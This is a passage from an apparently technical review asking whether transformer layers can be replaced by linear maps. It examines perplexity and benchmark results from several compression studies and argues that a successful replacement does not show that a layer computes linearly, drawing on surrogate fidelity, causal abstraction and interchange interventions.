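| 5 | Layer 14 | 27.17 | 0.0% |
| 6 | Layer 9 | 28.47 | +4.8% |
| 8 | Layer 8 | 32.78 | +20.6% |
| 12 | Layer 4 | 46.71 | +71.9% |

So five of the 24 sub-layers could become linear with no net rise in perplexity. Balogh suggests that later replacements did damage because layers further from the centre do more of the nonlinear computation. Layer 8 doesn't fit that explanation. Replacing it alone raised perplexity by 1.6%, the least of any layer tested in this model, but replacing it eighth added 6.4%, even after retraining. The effect of replacing it therefore depends heavily on what has already been replaced.

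### What retraining contributes

The table has no row for the original model after the same training, so it doesn't establish that the first five replacements did no harm. Retraining on Wikipedia text improves a model's predictions of Wikipedia text even with no layers replaced. If 50 steps of retraining would have lowered the original model's perplexity by 10%, a modified model that only matches the starting value has a perplexity about 11% higher than the retrained original would have.

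Whipp compared replacements for single sub-layers of the smaller GPT-2 with the original sub-layers. After each swap, Whipp froze the rest of the model and trained the replacement for 200 steps on Wikipedia text, then trained the original sub-layer in the same way.

| Sub-layer | Starting perplexity | Linear map, untrained | Linear map, healed | Original, healed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 64.25 | +0.8 | −6.9 | −20.7 |
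| GPT-2, layer 10 | 64.25 | +4.7 | +2.0 | −20.4 |
| llama-160m, layer 1 | 41.17 | +16.2 | −5.6 | −16.0 |

At layer 1 of GPT-2, the healed linear map beats the untouched model by 6.9 points because the training adapted it to Wikipedia, not because the nonlinearity was doing harm. The original sub-layer gains three times as much from the same training.

Healing can also exaggerate the difference between a layer and its surrogate. Before healing, replacing the sub-layer at layer 1 with a linear map raised the average loss by only about 0.01. After both versions were healed, the loss with the map was 0.27 higher than with the original. The full sub-layer has eight times as many parameters to adjust, so most of the new gap reflects what it could learn during healing rather than what it computed before. Whipp therefore judges how faithful a surrogate is by swapping it in without healing.

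Balogh did include a control in a longer experiment, which made layers 10 to 13 of GPT-2 Medium linear. Training the modified model on fresh Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps brought its perplexity 10.2% below the original model's, and further training brought it 13.5% below. The same amount of training lowered the unmodified model's perplexity by 14.8%. Keeping the nonlinear sub-layers therefore gave a perplexity about 1.5% lower than making them linear.

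Only a gated version beat the control, with an improvement of 17.3%. Each of its four layers mixes the outputs of a linear map and the full feed-forward sub-layer. Gates set the mixture, and Balogh trained them for another 3,000 steps. On average the linear map received 64% of the weight. Balogh concludes that the nonlinear sub-layers had been actively harmful at these depths. But the gated model still contains all four of them, along with the linear maps and about 262,000 gate parameters, so the additional path could explain the improvement. A fairer control would add trainable gates and a second path to the unmodified model without favouring linearity, but Balogh doesn't report one.

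On fiction, though, both models did worse than the original. After 2,000 steps, perplexity on LAMBADA was 38.6% higher for the ungated model and 19.7% higher for the gated one. Balogh attributes this to specialising in Wikipedia text, not to linearisation. But the rise was already 36.7% before any retraining, when the linear maps were the only change. It fell to 23.7% after 200 steps and then grew again, so both the maps and the specialisation probably contributed. The control's LAMBADA score would show how much each mattered, but the preprint reports the control's result only on Wikipedia.

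Given the control, the experiment is no longer evidence that nonlinearity was harmful. It shows only that, after enough retraining, GPT-2 Medium can do almost as well on Wikipedia with four linear feed-forward sub-layers as with the originals. The other layers had 2,000 steps to take over whatever the four had been doing, so the result mainly shows what the model can learn to do without the original four.

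### One map for eight layers

Methods that skip healing give cleaner evidence. Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, removed a run of consecutive layers and fitted a single matrix to make up for the whole run. If $x^{\text{mid}}$ is the stream just before the feed-forward part of the last layer that remains, $m$ that part's output, and $n$ the number of layers removed, they choose the matrix $T$ so that

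$$x^{\text{mid}} + mT \approx x^{l+n}.$$

With $T=I$, this is the same as skipping the run. Because $T$ multiplies only $m$, it can be multiplied into the last matrix of that feed-forward part, so the compressed model has no extra parameters.

The next table gives their results for Llama 3 8B Instruct with eight of its 32 layers removed and no retraining. Accuracy is the average over six multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing would score about 37.5%. "Cosine" means they fitted the matrix to match the direction of the target vectors instead of minimising squared error.

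| What takes the place of the eight layers | LAMBADA perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 3.1 | 70% |
| Nothing (layers skipped) | 2,217 | 58% |
| Rotation or reflection only | 701 | 60% |
| Rescaling of each coordinate | 89 | 62% |
| Any matrix, least squares | 21.2 | 62% |
| Any matrix, cosine | 15.9 | 63% |
| Any matrix, cosine, applied to the full stream | 13.5 | 64% |

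The bottom row properly tests whether the eight layers act linearly on their input, because in the other versions $T$ acts only on $m$, which is itself a nonlinear function of $x^{\text{mid}}$. The map of the full stream removes about 78% of the increase in average loss that skipping causes, so a single matrix supplies much of what the rest of the model uses from these layers. The model still performs much worse than the original, with the geometric mean probability of the correct answer falling from 32% to 7%.

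Much of the recovery may have little to do with imitating the layers' computation. Rescaling each coordinate of $m$ separately undoes about half of the increase in loss. Skipping eight layers leaves the stream at the wrong size for the layers that follow, and rescaling can partly correct that. Adding a constant vector might help too, but Shopkhoev and colleagues don't report a comparison that uses the run's mean output.

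The best matrix also depends on the text used for fitting. With the cosine method, a matrix fitted on instructions and answers gave a perplexity of 15.9 and an accuracy of 63%, while one fitted on ordinary web pages gave 25.1 and 58%. If the run of layers computed one fixed linear function, either text would yield nearly the same matrix, provided that both covered the space of inputs. The difference could come from attention rather than from nonlinear feed-forward parts, because the matrix also replaces eight layers of attention, and the best guess at the missing context changes with the kind of text. The choice of layers also depended on the calibration data, so the two matrices may not have replaced exactly the same run.

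Larger models keep more of their accuracy. With a quarter of the layers replaced, Llama 3.2 1B kept 88% of its average score and Llama 3 70B kept 97%. The 70B model kept 91% with 37.5% of its layers replaced. Models with more layers also tolerate skipping layers better, so these figures don't show that the larger model's layers are more linear.

### Separate maps for attention and feed-forward parts

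*From Layers to Submodules* (Cunegatti, Vukojevic and colleagues, 2026) replaces individual sub-layers instead of whole runs of layers. Its method, SUBFIT, chooses attention and feed-forward parts separately, anywhere in the network, and fits a linear map to each. The attention maps have a restricted rank, while the feed-forward maps can be any matrix. SUBFIT replaces the attention parts first, then uses the altered model's vectors to choose the feed-forward parts, which accounts for some of the shift in inputs.

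Cunegatti and colleagues replaced a quarter of Llama 3.2 3B in three ways and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. A single map for a run of consecutive layers gave 18.7, and separate maps for the attention and feed-forward parts of a consecutive run gave 22.5. One would expect the single map to do better if the errors of separate maps add up. Perplexity dropped to 16.7 when the separate maps could be placed anywhere in the network. Intact layers between the maps may have corrected some of the error, or the parts chosen may have been easier to replace.

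They also compared skipping with replacement for each kind of part, again using a quarter of the model's parts of that kind. The recovered share is measured against skipping because they did not test mean outputs.

| Parts changed | Original perplexity | Best result, skipped | Best result, linear maps | Recovered share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, attention | 7.8 | 10.1 | 9.5 | 23% |
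| Llama 3.2 3B, feed-forward | 7.8 | 45.3 | 14.0 | 67% |
| Qwen3 4B, attention | 13.7 | 36.7 | 24.1 | 42% |
| Qwen3 4B, feed-forward | 13.7 | 23.6 | 19.1 | 38% |

Each figure is the better result from two ways of choosing the parts, so in two rows (Llama's feed-forward parts and Qwen's attention) the skipped parts differ from those replaced with maps. Seven of Llama's feed-forward parts clearly matter, and linear maps can recover about two-thirds of what they contribute. In Qwen3, the maps for feed-forward parts recover little more than a third. The amount that linear maps can recover when they replace several layers therefore varies a good deal between models of similar size.

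Damage grows faster than the number of replaced parts. Averaged over five base models, SUBFIT multiplied perplexity by 1.40 with an eighth of the parts replaced, by 2.42 with a quarter, and by 5.76 with three-eighths. Replacing the third eighth raised average loss about two and a half times as much as replacing the first. Some of that difference arises because the method replaces the easiest parts first.

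### Written solutions to math problems

Cunegatti and colleagues also tested both methods on GSM8K. The table shows the percentage of problems the models solved without healing. The ReplaceMe results are for its cosine version.

| Model | Original | ReplaceMe, an eighth replaced | SUBFIT, an eighth replaced | ReplaceMe, a quarter replaced | SUBFIT, a quarter replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.7 | 40.9 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
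| Qwen3 4B | 84.0 | 39.7 | 60.7 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.2 | 30.0 | 24.1 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 51.0 | 22.0 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.2 | 65.3 | 56.3 | 16.7 | 8.3 |

With a quarter of their layers replaced using SUBFIT, these models kept between 80% and 89% of their average scores on twelve other benchmarks but solved almost none of the math problems. Llama 3.1 8B did best, solving 16.7% with ReplaceMe. Shrestha and colleagues had measured 0.9% for the same model with eight layers removed and not replaced. The two studies chose their layers differently, but the comparison suggests that a linear map recovers only about a fifth of the math accuracy lost by skipping layers.

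Perplexity did not predict which method would do better on GSM8K. With an eighth of Llama 3.2 3B replaced, SUBFIT had lower perplexity than ReplaceMe on the base model, but on the instruction-tuned version it solved 2.3% of the problems, while ReplaceMe solved 40.9%. Cunegatti and colleagues caution that GSM8K scores are sensitive to the prompt and unstable under compression, and a score that low could partly reflect answers in the wrong format. Both methods also replace attention, so these failures can't be attributed to missing nonlinearity in the feed-forward parts.

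## What a successful replacement shows about how a layer computes

With a quarter of their layers replaced by linear maps, the models that Cunegatti and colleagues tested kept most of their scores on twelve benchmarks but solved almost none of the school math problems. A researcher who had seen only the twelve benchmarks might have concluded that the replaced parts were nearly linear. That conclusion rests on a chain of inferences:

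1. With a linear map in the layer's place, the model keeps its score on a data set.
2. So, on that data set, the map computes nearly the same function as the layer.
3. So the layer computes a nearly linear function.
4. So the layer works, more or less, by multiplying its input by a matrix.

A replacement experiment measures only whether the score survives. Each inference after that needs evidence of its own.

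The same difficulty, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the proxy fidelity problem, arises whenever researchers study a simplified stand-in for a network. The stand-in may reproduce the network's behaviour without its mechanisms, and may contain features and circuits that the network lacks. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which is about when open models can explain closed ones, separates four kinds of agreement between two models. The first is making the same predictions. The second and third are that, when a researcher removes parts of the input, the models' predictions change in the same way and their internal states change in the same way. The fourth is that one model's internal states can be used to predict how much each part of the input matters to the other model's predictions. Perplexity after a replacement gives evidence only about the first kind.

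### From an unchanged score to an unchanged function

Let $f$ be the layer's update, $s$ the linear map that replaces it, and $R$ everything the network does after that layer. An unchanged score means the predictions $R(x+s(x))$ are on average about as good as $R(x+f(x))$. But $s(x)$ need not be close to $f(x)$, because the layer may be redundant.

This objection is much weaker if the map does far better than skipping the layer or using its mean output, and also predicts the layer's update well on held-out text. It is then reasonable to accept that the map computes nearly the same function as the layer on that kind of text.

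A bolder reply is that errors that don't affect the predictions don't count, because a layer's function is whatever it contributes to the final output. This is consistent, but it makes the function depend on the rest of the network. An error that has no effect while later layers are intact can raise the loss once linear maps replace those layers. In GPT-2 Medium, making Balogh's twelve replacements together raised the loss far more than the sum of the increases from making each one alone. If function means contribution to the output, a feed-forward part could be "nearly linear" while its neighbours are intact and stop being so when linear maps replace them, even though its own weights haven't changed.

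### From the tested text to other inputs

A replacement that matches a layer perfectly on one data set may still differ from it on other inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in small transformers, on tasks with a clear division between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. One task was a language of nested brackets with 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten levels deep. Two-layer models with 32-entry vectors learned it from 200,000 sequences. Friedman and colleagues then tested whether the models could choose the right closing bracket when it came at least ten positions after the opening one. The models were perfect on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training, nearly perfect on new patterns, and right about 75% of the time on deeper nesting.

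Friedman and colleagues then simplified attention in the second layer. Attention compares a "query" vector from the current token with a "key" vector from each available token and gives closer matches more weight. In one version, they projected the queries and keys onto the few strongest directions in a sample of 1,000 training sequences. In another, they replaced each query and key with the nearest of several cluster centres fitted to the same sample. A third version put all the attention on the best-matching token and required no data.

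With four directions, the simplified model made almost all the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were still nearly all correct. A version with eight directions did badly at nesting depths of 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. A version that put all its attention on one token matched the original well except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Judging a model by its simplified version can therefore make it look either less or more capable on new inputs than it is.

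The strongest directions seemed to carry coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. These were enough for the easier sequences, but the original model needed finer distinctions for the new ones.

For the second task, Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions. They then simplified one attention head at a time and counted how often the simplified model agreed with the original where the original was right. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and keywords. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in another language. There was no clear gap for Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because other cues in human-written code help identify the right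 bracket.

These experiments used small models and simplified the queries and keys, so they don't measure how badly a linear surrogate for a whole layer would generalise. But they test the same reasoning. The researchers fitted a simpler component to recorded activations and found that it matched the original on similar data, but not on other data that the original handled well.

Friedman and colleagues accept that fitting the simplification to a broader sample might close some of the gaps. They add that this may not be enough, because a feature can be important for new inputs and still account for little of the variance. Linear maps fitted by least squares have the same weakness.

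Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, offer a geometric explanation of such failures. They study networks that rebuild a model's activations from a few active features out of many thousands. One type, the transcoder, predicts a feed-forward sub-layer's output from its input, so it can replace the sub-layer, as a linear surrogate can. When the text differs from what the transcoder was trained on, the activations may vary most in directions that it did not learn to produce.

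Let $P_{\text{new}}$ be the projection onto the $r$ strongest directions in the new activations, and $P_{\text{fit}}$ the projection onto the $r$ strongest directions in the transcoder's output. Lim and colleagues prove that using the old directions instead of the best ones adds a squared error of at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert P_{\text{new}}-P_{\text{fit}}\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $\gamma$ measures how far the $r$-th direction exceeds the next one in strength. Any mismatch therefore has a cost, provided that $\gamma$ is above zero.

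Their remedy adjusts the output directions using about 2,000 vectors from the new text, without changing which features are active. On prompts designed to provoke false statements, using a transcoder's output in GPT-2 changed the loss by 0.047 before the adjustment and by 0.0014 afterwards. Their main comparisons cover only new kinds of text, so we can't tell from them how much of the 0.047 came from the change of text. Geometry doesn't explain everything. Rotating the directions into line with the new ones removed the mismatch, but a measure of how much the transcoder's leading features affect the prediction fell from 0.74 to 0.44. The measure rose to 0.96 only when they also refitted the directions to the new activations.

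If a linear map has to be refitted for each kind of text, its success on one kind doesn't show that a single fixed matrix approximates the layer on all text.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter standard than an average over recorded tokens. They require the stand-in to be close to the original on every vector in a chosen set $\mathcal X$:

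$$\lVert f(x)-s(x)\rVert_\infty\le\delta\quad\text{for all }x\in\mathcal X ,$$

where the norm is the largest error in any coordinate. The set can include every vector that results from replacing words in a sentence with synonyms, and the points between those vectors. Software can then prove an upper limit on $\delta$, while a search for bad cases gives a lower limit. In GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers. The residual stream also tends to grow with depth, so part of that rise may reflect larger vectors, since $\delta$ measures absolute error.

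Ladner and Althoff also found that swapping one word for a synonym often changed which features were most active in the stand-ins. The model itself changed its next-token prediction for 21% of such swaps, and a faithful stand-in should change when the model does, so this finding alone doesn't show that the stand-ins were unfaithful.

### One matrix for all inputs or a different matrix for each

A layer is linear if one matrix gives the right output for every input. People easily confuse this with the much weaker claim that, for each input, some matrix gives the right output.

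A layer that returns the larger of two numbers shows the difference. It needs only one unit with the ReLU activation $\max(0,z)$:

$$\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\max(0,\,x_1-x_2).$$

The weights (1, 0) give the exact output when $x_1$ is larger, and the weights (0, 1) do when $x_2$ is larger. If the recorded inputs are (3, 1), (4, 0), (1, 3) and (0, 4), the outputs are 3, 4, 3 and 4. A separate set of weights for each input reproduces all four outputs, but the best single linear map predicts 3.5 for every input, which gives an R² of 0.

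Exact matrices for individual inputs exist for any function, however nonlinear. If $x$ is a non-zero row vector, the matrix

$$A(x)=\frac{x^{\top}f(x)}{\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

satisfies $xA(x)=f(x)$. The existence of such a matrix therefore reveals nothing about $f$. What matters for a surrogate is how much the matrix has to change from one input to the next.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, constructs more informative matrices from the model's own weights. Golden runs a model on a text and then holds three things constant at the values they took: the divisor in each normalisation step, the attention weights, and the nonlinear factor in each activation function. Everything else is linear in the vectors of the input tokens. This gives one matrix $J_i$ for each input token, and the final vector is

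$$y=\sum_i J_i(x)\,x_i .$$

In versions of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, the relative error was about one in a million at standard numerical precision.

That accuracy follows from how Golden builds the matrices, so it isn't evidence that the models are close to linear. For example, $x^2$ can be written as $x\cdot x$. Holding one factor constant at 3 gives the linear function $3x$, which is correct at $x=3$. At 3.1 it gives 9.3 instead of 9.61, so it predicts less than half of the increase from 9. Golden notes that the language model matrices likewise reproduce the output only for the text used to compute them, and that the matrices for a nearby input can be very different. "Locally linear" in the title therefore means linear at a single point. This is weaker than in the ReLU example, where the same weights stay correct over a whole region.

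The matrices are still useful for studying individual predictions. For a prompt about a bridge near San Francisco, Golden found that their leading directions corresponded to words such as "bridge" and "highway". In another experiment, Golden computed a matrix from the phrase "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into a middle layer of Qwen 3 8B while the model continued the text "Here is a painting of the". The model then described the Golden Gate Bridge. The matrix's output introduced the subject of the text used to compute it, which a general replacement for a layer must not do.

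Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, use linear maps to predict how a model responds to small changes. They follow the vector of the last token in a prompt and hold the other tokens' vectors fixed. At each layer, they compute the matrix of derivatives, which describes how a small change in the incoming vector alters the outgoing one. They reduce these matrices to 32 dimensions. One dimension represents a concept such as toxicity or positive sentiment, and the others are mostly directions in which a small change along the concept's dimension would move the vector in later layers.

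The resulting chain of matrices predicts how much a push at each layer will change the concept's strength at the end. Nettasinghe and Joseph compared these predictions with measured effects on ten classification tasks. The table shows the average correlations across layers.

| Model | Rank correlation | Ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.995 | 0.997 |

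The fit improves with model size, even though 32 dimensions are a smaller share of the larger models' vectors. But three models from one family are weak evidence for a general rule about scale, and the improvement wasn't uniform across tasks. Correlation also ignores the overall scale of the effects, so predictions that were all half as large as the measured effects would still have a correlation of 1.

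The residual connection may account for some of the agreement. If every layer passed a push on unchanged, the effect of a push at layer $k$ would be $v_k\cdot v_L$, the overlap between the concept's direction at that layer and its direction at the final layer. Differences in the effect across layers would then depend only on how the concept's direction changes with depth. Comparing the 32-dimensional model with this simpler prediction would show how much the derivatives contribute.

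These results don't support replacing a layer with one matrix. Any smooth function is nearly linear close enough to a given point, and Nettasinghe and Joseph compute new derivatives for each prompt. They describe their model as deliberately local and don't offer it as a global law of transformer computation. A surrogate with a fixed matrix $A$ makes an error of $x\big(A(x)-A\big)$ on each token, which can be large even if $A(x)$ is exact everywhere. Golden's algebra also applies to Mistral 7B, yet Salfati's single linear maps miss much of the update in that model's middle layers.

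### From the function to the mechanism

A layer could even match one linear map on every possible input and still have nonlinear parts. Two ReLU units can compute

$$\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)=x .$$

The function is exactly linear, but the units that compute it are nonlinear. Switching off the unit that handles negative inputs changes the output to $\max(0,x)$. The surrogate can't predict this result because it only multiplies by 1 and has no part that corresponds to that unit.

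Whether this matters depends on the level at which one describes the mechanism. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a formal account of when a simple model is a faithful description of a more detailed one. It requires a map $\tau$ that translates states of the detailed model $L$ into states of the simple model $H$, and a map $\omega$ that translates interventions on $L$ into interventions on $H$. The simple model is an exact description if

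$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(L_I)\big)=\mathrm{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(I)}\big)$$

for every intervention $I$ that $\omega$ translates, where "Solve" gives the values of all the variables after the intervention. In other words, changing the detailed model and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and making it in the simple model.

The natural variables to match between a layer and its surrogate are the residual stream just before and just after the layer. The definition allows a simple model to leave out details, so the matrix doesn't need counterparts to the layer's hidden units. But the surrogate must still give the right output when a researcher changes the incoming stream.

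A common way to make such changes is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the model on one text, the base, but sets an internal variable to the value it had on another text, the source. They then do the same in the simple model and check whether the two models' outputs agree. Geiger and colleagues point out that if the base and the source are the same text, the intervention changes nothing and the test reduces to comparing ordinary outputs.

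A small example shows what that special case can miss. Suppose a layer reads two features of the stream, $a$ and $b$, each equal to 0 or 1, and adds $\max(0,a+b-1)$, which is 1 only when both features are present. If they always occur together in the calibration data, the linear map $(a+b)/2$ fits the layer perfectly. But if we take a base text with both features and set $b$ to 0, its value in a source text that has neither, the layer adds 0 and the map adds 0.5. Every linear map that fits the calibration data fails in at least one of the cases where only one feature is present. Its constant must be 0 and its two weights must sum to 1, but getting both cases right would require both weights to be 0.

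Researchers who work with replacement models already rely on interventions for this reason. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses an earlier study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers used a replacement model to graph the steps. The graph was a hypothesis about the original model until they tested it by intervening.

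A good reply to the demand for interventions is that every explanation leaves something out. The weights already give a complete low-level description of the network, but that description doesn't help anyone understand the model. If a linear map closely matches the layer on the inputs that matter, one could say that it explains the layer as well as anything can. An intervention may also create a combination of features that never occurs in real text, so the map's failure in that case might be irrelevant.

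Geiger and colleagues allow for this view by defining approximate as well as exact abstraction. The approximate version measures how closely the two models agree, summarises that agreement over a chosen distribution of interventions, for example by averaging, and compares the result with a threshold. This makes the reply precise, but someone still has to choose the distribution and the threshold.

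The right inputs for testing a surrogate depend on the purpose of the explanation. For compressing a model that will only process one kind of text, unaltered examples of that text may be enough. Friedman and colleagues' results show that they aren't enough for predicting how the model will handle unfamiliar problems. Someone who wants to know what would happen without feature $b$ needs the surrogate to be accurate on inputs without $b$, even if they are rare. A surrogate that will work alongside others also has to be accurate on altered inputs. A successful replacement therefore justifies calling a map a good approximation to a layer for stated inputs and a stated purpose, but not the stronger claim that the layer works by multiplying by a matrix.

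### A block from another model as a control

When a linear surrogate fails, it can be unclear whether the map was inadequate or any replacement would have failed there. Zeng, Feng and Chen (*Who Asks, Who Answers*, 2026) addressed this by trying a block from a different model in the same place. They studied Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0, two families of hybrid language models. Most layers in these models use "linear attention", which stores the preceding text in a state of fixed size, and a few use ordinary softmax attention. Despite the name, a linear-attention layer is not a linear map of its input.

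Zeng and colleagues used a task of looking up a value in a list. Each prompt contained eight pairs such as "mango=wood", followed by a question about one of them. They found that a softmax layer retrieves the value, and that a block of linear-attention layers just before it, which they call the Address block, determines which pair the value comes from.

An interchange intervention established the Address block's role. Putting the block's output at the last token of one prompt into another prompt with the same list but a different question made Qwen3.5 9B answer the first prompt's question in 97% to 99% of cases. Removing the block's linear attention would have suggested a much smaller role, because accuracy on the main prompt format stayed at 100%. Later softmax layers could still find the answer, but the softmax layer that normally retrieves it put only 6% of its attention on the right pair,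 down from 83%.

Zeng and colleagues then removed the whole block from one model and tried three replacements. The first was a linear map applied to each token separately. The second was the Address block from a model in the other family, with fitted linear maps to convert vectors between the two models. The third was the same Address block with its linear attention switched off, so it no longer moved information between tokens. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

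| Model tested | Source of foreign block | Block removed | Linear map | Foreign block, linear attention off | Foreign block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 1B | Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | Granite 4.0 1B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Granite 4.0 7B | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, cut off after layer 19 | Granite 4.0 7B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

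In the two smaller models, the foreign block restored accuracy to 0.92 and 0.95, while the linear map reached at most 0.28. Since the foreign block worked in the same position, the linear map's failure isn't just the result of disturbing the model. A version of the foreign block without linear attention has the same conversion maps and feed-forward parts, but it reached only 0.28 in both models, so the movement of information between tokens must be what restored accuracy.

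This also limits what we can conclude about linearity from the linear map's failure, because a map that sees only one token can't bring information about the question to the last token. A linear map that received the vectors of all the tokens in the question would be a fairer test.

The experiments with the foreign block support a shared role at a higher level, in which each block works out which pair to look up. They don't show that the two models do the same thing in detail, and the models' linear-attention layers update their stored state by different rules. Exchanging outputs also supports a shared role. When Zeng and colleagues converted the Address block's output from one small model and inserted it into the other, the second model answered the first model's question in 98% of cases in one direction and 91% in the other.

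The control works less well in the larger pair. Granite 4.0 7B uses two Address blocks, and replacing both with the block from Qwen3.5 9B gave an accuracy of 0.94. Replacing Qwen's block with Granite's two gave only 0.46, compared with 0.35 when the block was missing and 0.75 for the intact model, so Granite's blocks recovered little more than a quarter of the lost accuracy. Zeng and colleagues had to run Granite's two blocks without the softmax layer that normally separates them, which may explain part of the failure. They also had to cut Qwen3.5 9B off after layer 19, because its later layers would otherwise have compensated for the missing block.

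In the same experiments, Zeng and colleagues replaced the first three layers of Qwen3.5 9B with one linear map for each token. Accuracy on the lookup task stayed at 100%, but perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.6 to 44.7. The linear map supplied everything the lookup task needed from the three layers, but much less than the model needs for ordinary text.

Qwen3.5 27B uses several Address blocks together. Transplanting all their outputs from another prompt changes the answer in 98% of cases, yet removing the blocks leaves accuracy at 100%. Replacing them with linear maps could therefore leave accuracy unchanged even if the maps reproduced nothing the blocks do. A more informative test would give the linear maps the inputs that the blocks receive from a prompt with a different question, and check whether the model then answers that question.
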